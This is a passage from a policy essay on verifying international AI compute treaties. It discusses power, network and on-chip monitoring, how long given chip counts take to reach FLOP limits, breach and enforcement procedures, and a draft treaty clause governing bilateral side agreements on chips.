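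*Power monitoring* shows roughly the most computing a site can do, without relying on the owner's claims. A data centre that draws 1 megawatt can run about 1,000 H100 chips. But a power meter cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 technical mechanisms, found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

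*Network monitoring* provides another clue because, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could even require slower connections, so that a site could run models but not train large ones. This would become less useful if developers found ways to train over slower connections.

Software can combine power, network and chip data to classify a site's work. In tests with cooperative operators, such classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But when few jobs are AI training, most of the flags can be wrong. If a cloud company runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the classifier is right about 95% of each kind, it will correctly flag 19 jobs and wrongly flag 49. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof of a breach. Nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers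 work when operators try to disguise their work.

*On-chip metering* would count operations inside the chip. H100s already have performance counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are not secure enough for a treaty. One proposed design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip and would take up less than 1% of its area. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, plus four years to put them into enough chips. If the companies started at the end of 2026, a treaty could begin relying on these functions sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

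The table uses Ansari's ratings for power monitoring, workload classification and on-chip metering.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Where declared chips should be | Undeclared chips and the use of declared ones | Needs no new technology, but states have not set one up internationally |
| Data centre inspection | How many chips a known site holds | Sites that nobody has identified | Needs no new technology, but no international inspectorate exists |
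| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site could do | Whether the work is AI training | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Whether a job resembles AI training | Whether it works on uncooperative operators | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Whether an owner could defeat the meter | Proposed designs without working prototypes |

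A bilateral agreement signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mainly on registers, inspectors and meters. Ansari argues that on-chip devices do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors apply the same standard to their seals. People would still have to be on site to look for that evidence.

### A looser threshold and a wrong chip count

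If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's full speed, then 1,000 chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the time for other numbers of chips and other limits.

| Chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
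| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

Suppose a common treaty sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and states A and B agree to raise it tenfold between themselves. A company with 1,000 chips had to stop training after 29 days but may now continue for 290. A company that can afford 10,000 chips reaches the new limit in the same 29 days. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, ten times as much compute has about the same effect as two years of progress in algorithms.

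A counting error can have a similar effect without any change to the text. If B's register lists 1,000 chips but B has 1,100, the 100 uncounted chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days. The number of uncounted chips matters more than the percentage. A state with a million chips and a register accurate to within 1% could have 10,000 uncounted chips, enough to reach the limit in three days. This is the worst case, because it assumes that all the missing chips work and are used together, and many might be scattered or broken. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces the uncertainty by treating broken chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction.

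An agreement that keeps the common threshold but lets B report its own chips without checks could do more damage than one that openly raises the threshold. Other states can read a higher threshold in a published agreement and object to it, but the agreement would not show them that B's chip count was wrong.

The same figures are a serious argument for a looser limit. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month and would probably be too small for satellites to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which even 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach. States could verify that limit far more easily, although it would allow a thousand times as much training compute. A and B might honestly prefer a limit they can check to one they can't. But if they can't verify the common limit, neither can the other parties,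 so A and B should propose changing it for everyone.

### Who decides that a state has broken the agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets out a procedure for moving from an unexplained meter reading to a finding of breach, and from there to enforcement. A party that suspects another of a breach must notify it, and the suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining party can ask the Council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

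Even this fast procedure may be too slow, because a state with 10,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP two days before its explanation was due. Controlling training before it starts is therefore more valuable than punishing a state afterwards, at least at known sites. The draft does this by requiring inspectors to approve medium-sized runs in advance. Scholefield and colleagues would give safety institutes the power to pause development, which has the same advantage if the institutes use it early enough.

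The larger problem is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres and, apparently, any finding against itself. Other states would then have to give up or act alone. The draft allows any party with credible evidence to take "protective actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage and military strikes, which the Council would review afterwards. It bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that basis is doubtful because the Charter's article on self-defence refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. In any case, a small state could hardly use this power against either Council member.

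A bilateral agreement has a different weakness if state A is state B's only chip supplier. A can respond to a breach by stopping deliveries, but it may not want to. Suppose the sales are worth 10 to A, and B's breach harms A by 4 and all other states by a total of 20. Stopping sales would prevent a total harm of 24, but A would lose 10 to avoid a loss of 4, so it has a reason to overlook the breach. If A breaks the agreement, B has no chips to withhold.

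The situation is worse if A is also the only inspector. A can ignore a problem to protect its sales, or allege one to get a better price, and B has no neutral body to ask for a second opinion. Argentina and Brazil avoided this in their nuclear agreement by having the International Atomic Energy Agency reach its own conclusions.

Other states can also supply some of the leverage that B lacks. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and South Korean memory for its AI chips. If the common treaty's parties agreed in advance to suspend such supplies after an independent finding of breach, A would have something to lose. B could not arrange this in an agreement with A alone.

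### A model clause

The following clause is the author's own draft. It belongs in the common treaty, because A and B cannot give an outside body authority over other states' agreements. Until such a treaty exists, two governments could put a version of the clause in their own agreement and promise to adopt the treaty's limit later.

> **Side agreements on compute**
>
> 1. *Floor.* No Party shall make or apply a side agreement that permits training above this Convention's compute threshold, exempts any chip, site or training run from its registration, inspection or reporting rules, or promises to support another state's request for an exception. Parties may agree on a lower threshold or additional checks.
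> 2. *Coverage.* This Article applies to all agreements and arrangements on AI chips, computing power or model training, binding or non-binding, whatever their date, with Parties or non-Parties. A Party may provide chips or computing power to a non-Party only if the non-Party agrees in writing to apply this Convention's threshold and checks to them.
> 3. *Notice and publication.* A Party shall send the Secretariat the full text of a side agreement, including annexes and side letters, at least 90 days before it takes effect or, for an existing agreement, within 90 days of joining this Convention. Provisions that only add tests, inspections or reports may take effect as soon as the Secretariat has received the full text. The Secretariat shall publish the text, leaving out only details that would endanger the security of a site or model.
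> 4. *Review and breach.* Five independent experts, none of them from the states concerned, shall examine the full text and decide by majority within 60 days whether it complies with this Article. Except as paragraph 3 allows, a new side agreement shall not take effect without their approval. The experts shall also decide claims that a state has broken paragraph 1. If they find a breach, all Parties shall suspend deliveries of AI chips and chip-making equipment to that state until the experts find that the breach has ended.
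> 5. *Shared data.* Parties shall send chip counts, meter readings and inspection reports obtained under a side agreement to this Convention's technical body when they send them to each other.
> 6. *Adjustment.* When this Convention's threshold falls or its checks become stricter, the new rules shall replace any weaker ones in a side agreement on the same day. When this Convention's rules become looser, stricter rules in a side agreement shall continue until its parties change them.

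The first paragraph uses a number because disagreements about Basel's equivalence test showed how hard it is to compare general standards of soundness. Here a lower threshold is always a stricter standard, and A and B cannot make up for a higher threshold with better tests. The paragraph also protects the registration and inspection rules, since an inaccurate count can do as much harm as a looser limit. A compute limit is only a rough measure of danger. Tests of the finished model measure danger more directly, but the UK's AI safety institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has warned that these tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty could require both, with the compute limit as the part that side agreements cannot change.

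Paragraph 2 covers non-binding documents because Canada and the United States used one for their plastics trade. In deals with non-parties, the party that supplies the chips bears the duty, as the exporting party does under the nuclear treaty. The text includes "computing power" so that a party cannot rent out chips on terms that would be unlawful for a sale.

The notice period gives other states time to object before deliveries begin. Article 41's notice rule would not be enough because it does not cover agreements with non-parties. Side letters need a specific mention because they may contain the most important terms, as the classified letters in the US–Saudi nuclear deal may.

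The Basel Convention most clearly lacks outside review. The experts should not act as government delegates, because delegates' own governments may rely on similar side agreements. Majority voting prevents any one expert from blocking a decision. Paragraphs 3 and 4 make exceptions for provisions that only add checks, so A and B can begin joint testing once the Secretariat has their text, while their chip sales wait for notice and review.

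With shared data, the technical body can compare the two governments' records even if neither government wants it to. Suppose A reports that it shipped 50,000 chips to B, but B's register shows 49,000. The difference could be a clerical mistake, but 1,000 chips could also perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. If A and B keep both lists to themselves, no other party will know about the discrepancy.

Automatic adjustment is necessary because a fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve after two years what took 9 × 10^24 at the start. The treaty's parties might then lower the threshold to 10^23. Without paragraph 6, A and B could claim that their agreement entitled them to keep the old figure.

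A clause on side agreements cannot stop the parties from loosening the treaty itself. A treaty with a two-member council would need a separate safeguard, such as requiring two-thirds of all parties to approve any increase in the threshold.

### Secrecy, delay and participation

Governments will object that chip counts and inspection reports reveal military capacity. The clause allows the Secretariat to withhold sensitive details from the public, but the experts and the technical body would still see them. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, and they would forbid inspectors to take data from a training facility. These measures reduce the risk, but a body that holds every party's chip locations would still be an obvious target for spies. The clause also leaves intelligence reports out of the shared data. Intelligence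 services commonly share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission, and they might stop sharing if a treaty overrode that condition.

A 90-day review could be expensive because AI chips typically last only a few years. If they last four years and lose value evenly, a 90-day delay costs about 6% of their value, or roughly $60 million on a $1 billion order. But governments can submit the agreement while the factory is making the chips or builders are finishing the data centre, so the review need not add 90 days to the project. Urgent replacements for failed chips could have a shorter procedure, as long as the total number of chips stayed the same.

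The most serious objection to this clause is that fewer states would join. The Council of Europe's convention attracted signatures partly because its text was flexible, and a government that wants to stay free to make private deals would have good reason to avoid the clause. MIRI's answer is to make membership valuable by giving parties access to shared computing clusters and poorer states technical help, while non-parties would face restrictions on chips and bans on their AI services. This could work well if the main chip suppliers joined.

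If the United States stayed outside the treaty, B would have an incentive to stay out too. B could join and refuse American chips that came with weaker rules, or it could stay out and buy them. Most governments that want large data centres would probably buy the chips. The clause cannot solve this, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. They outline a gradual path in which the United States and China first exchange information and notify each other of large training runs, then other states join in the disclosures, and binding limits come later.

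The clause could take effect in a similar order, starting with publication and data sharing. These would burden a new party relatively little and would expose many weak side agreements, even without a power to block them. Prior review and the suspension of supplies could start once the states that control most chip production had joined, since a suspension would have little effect without those states.
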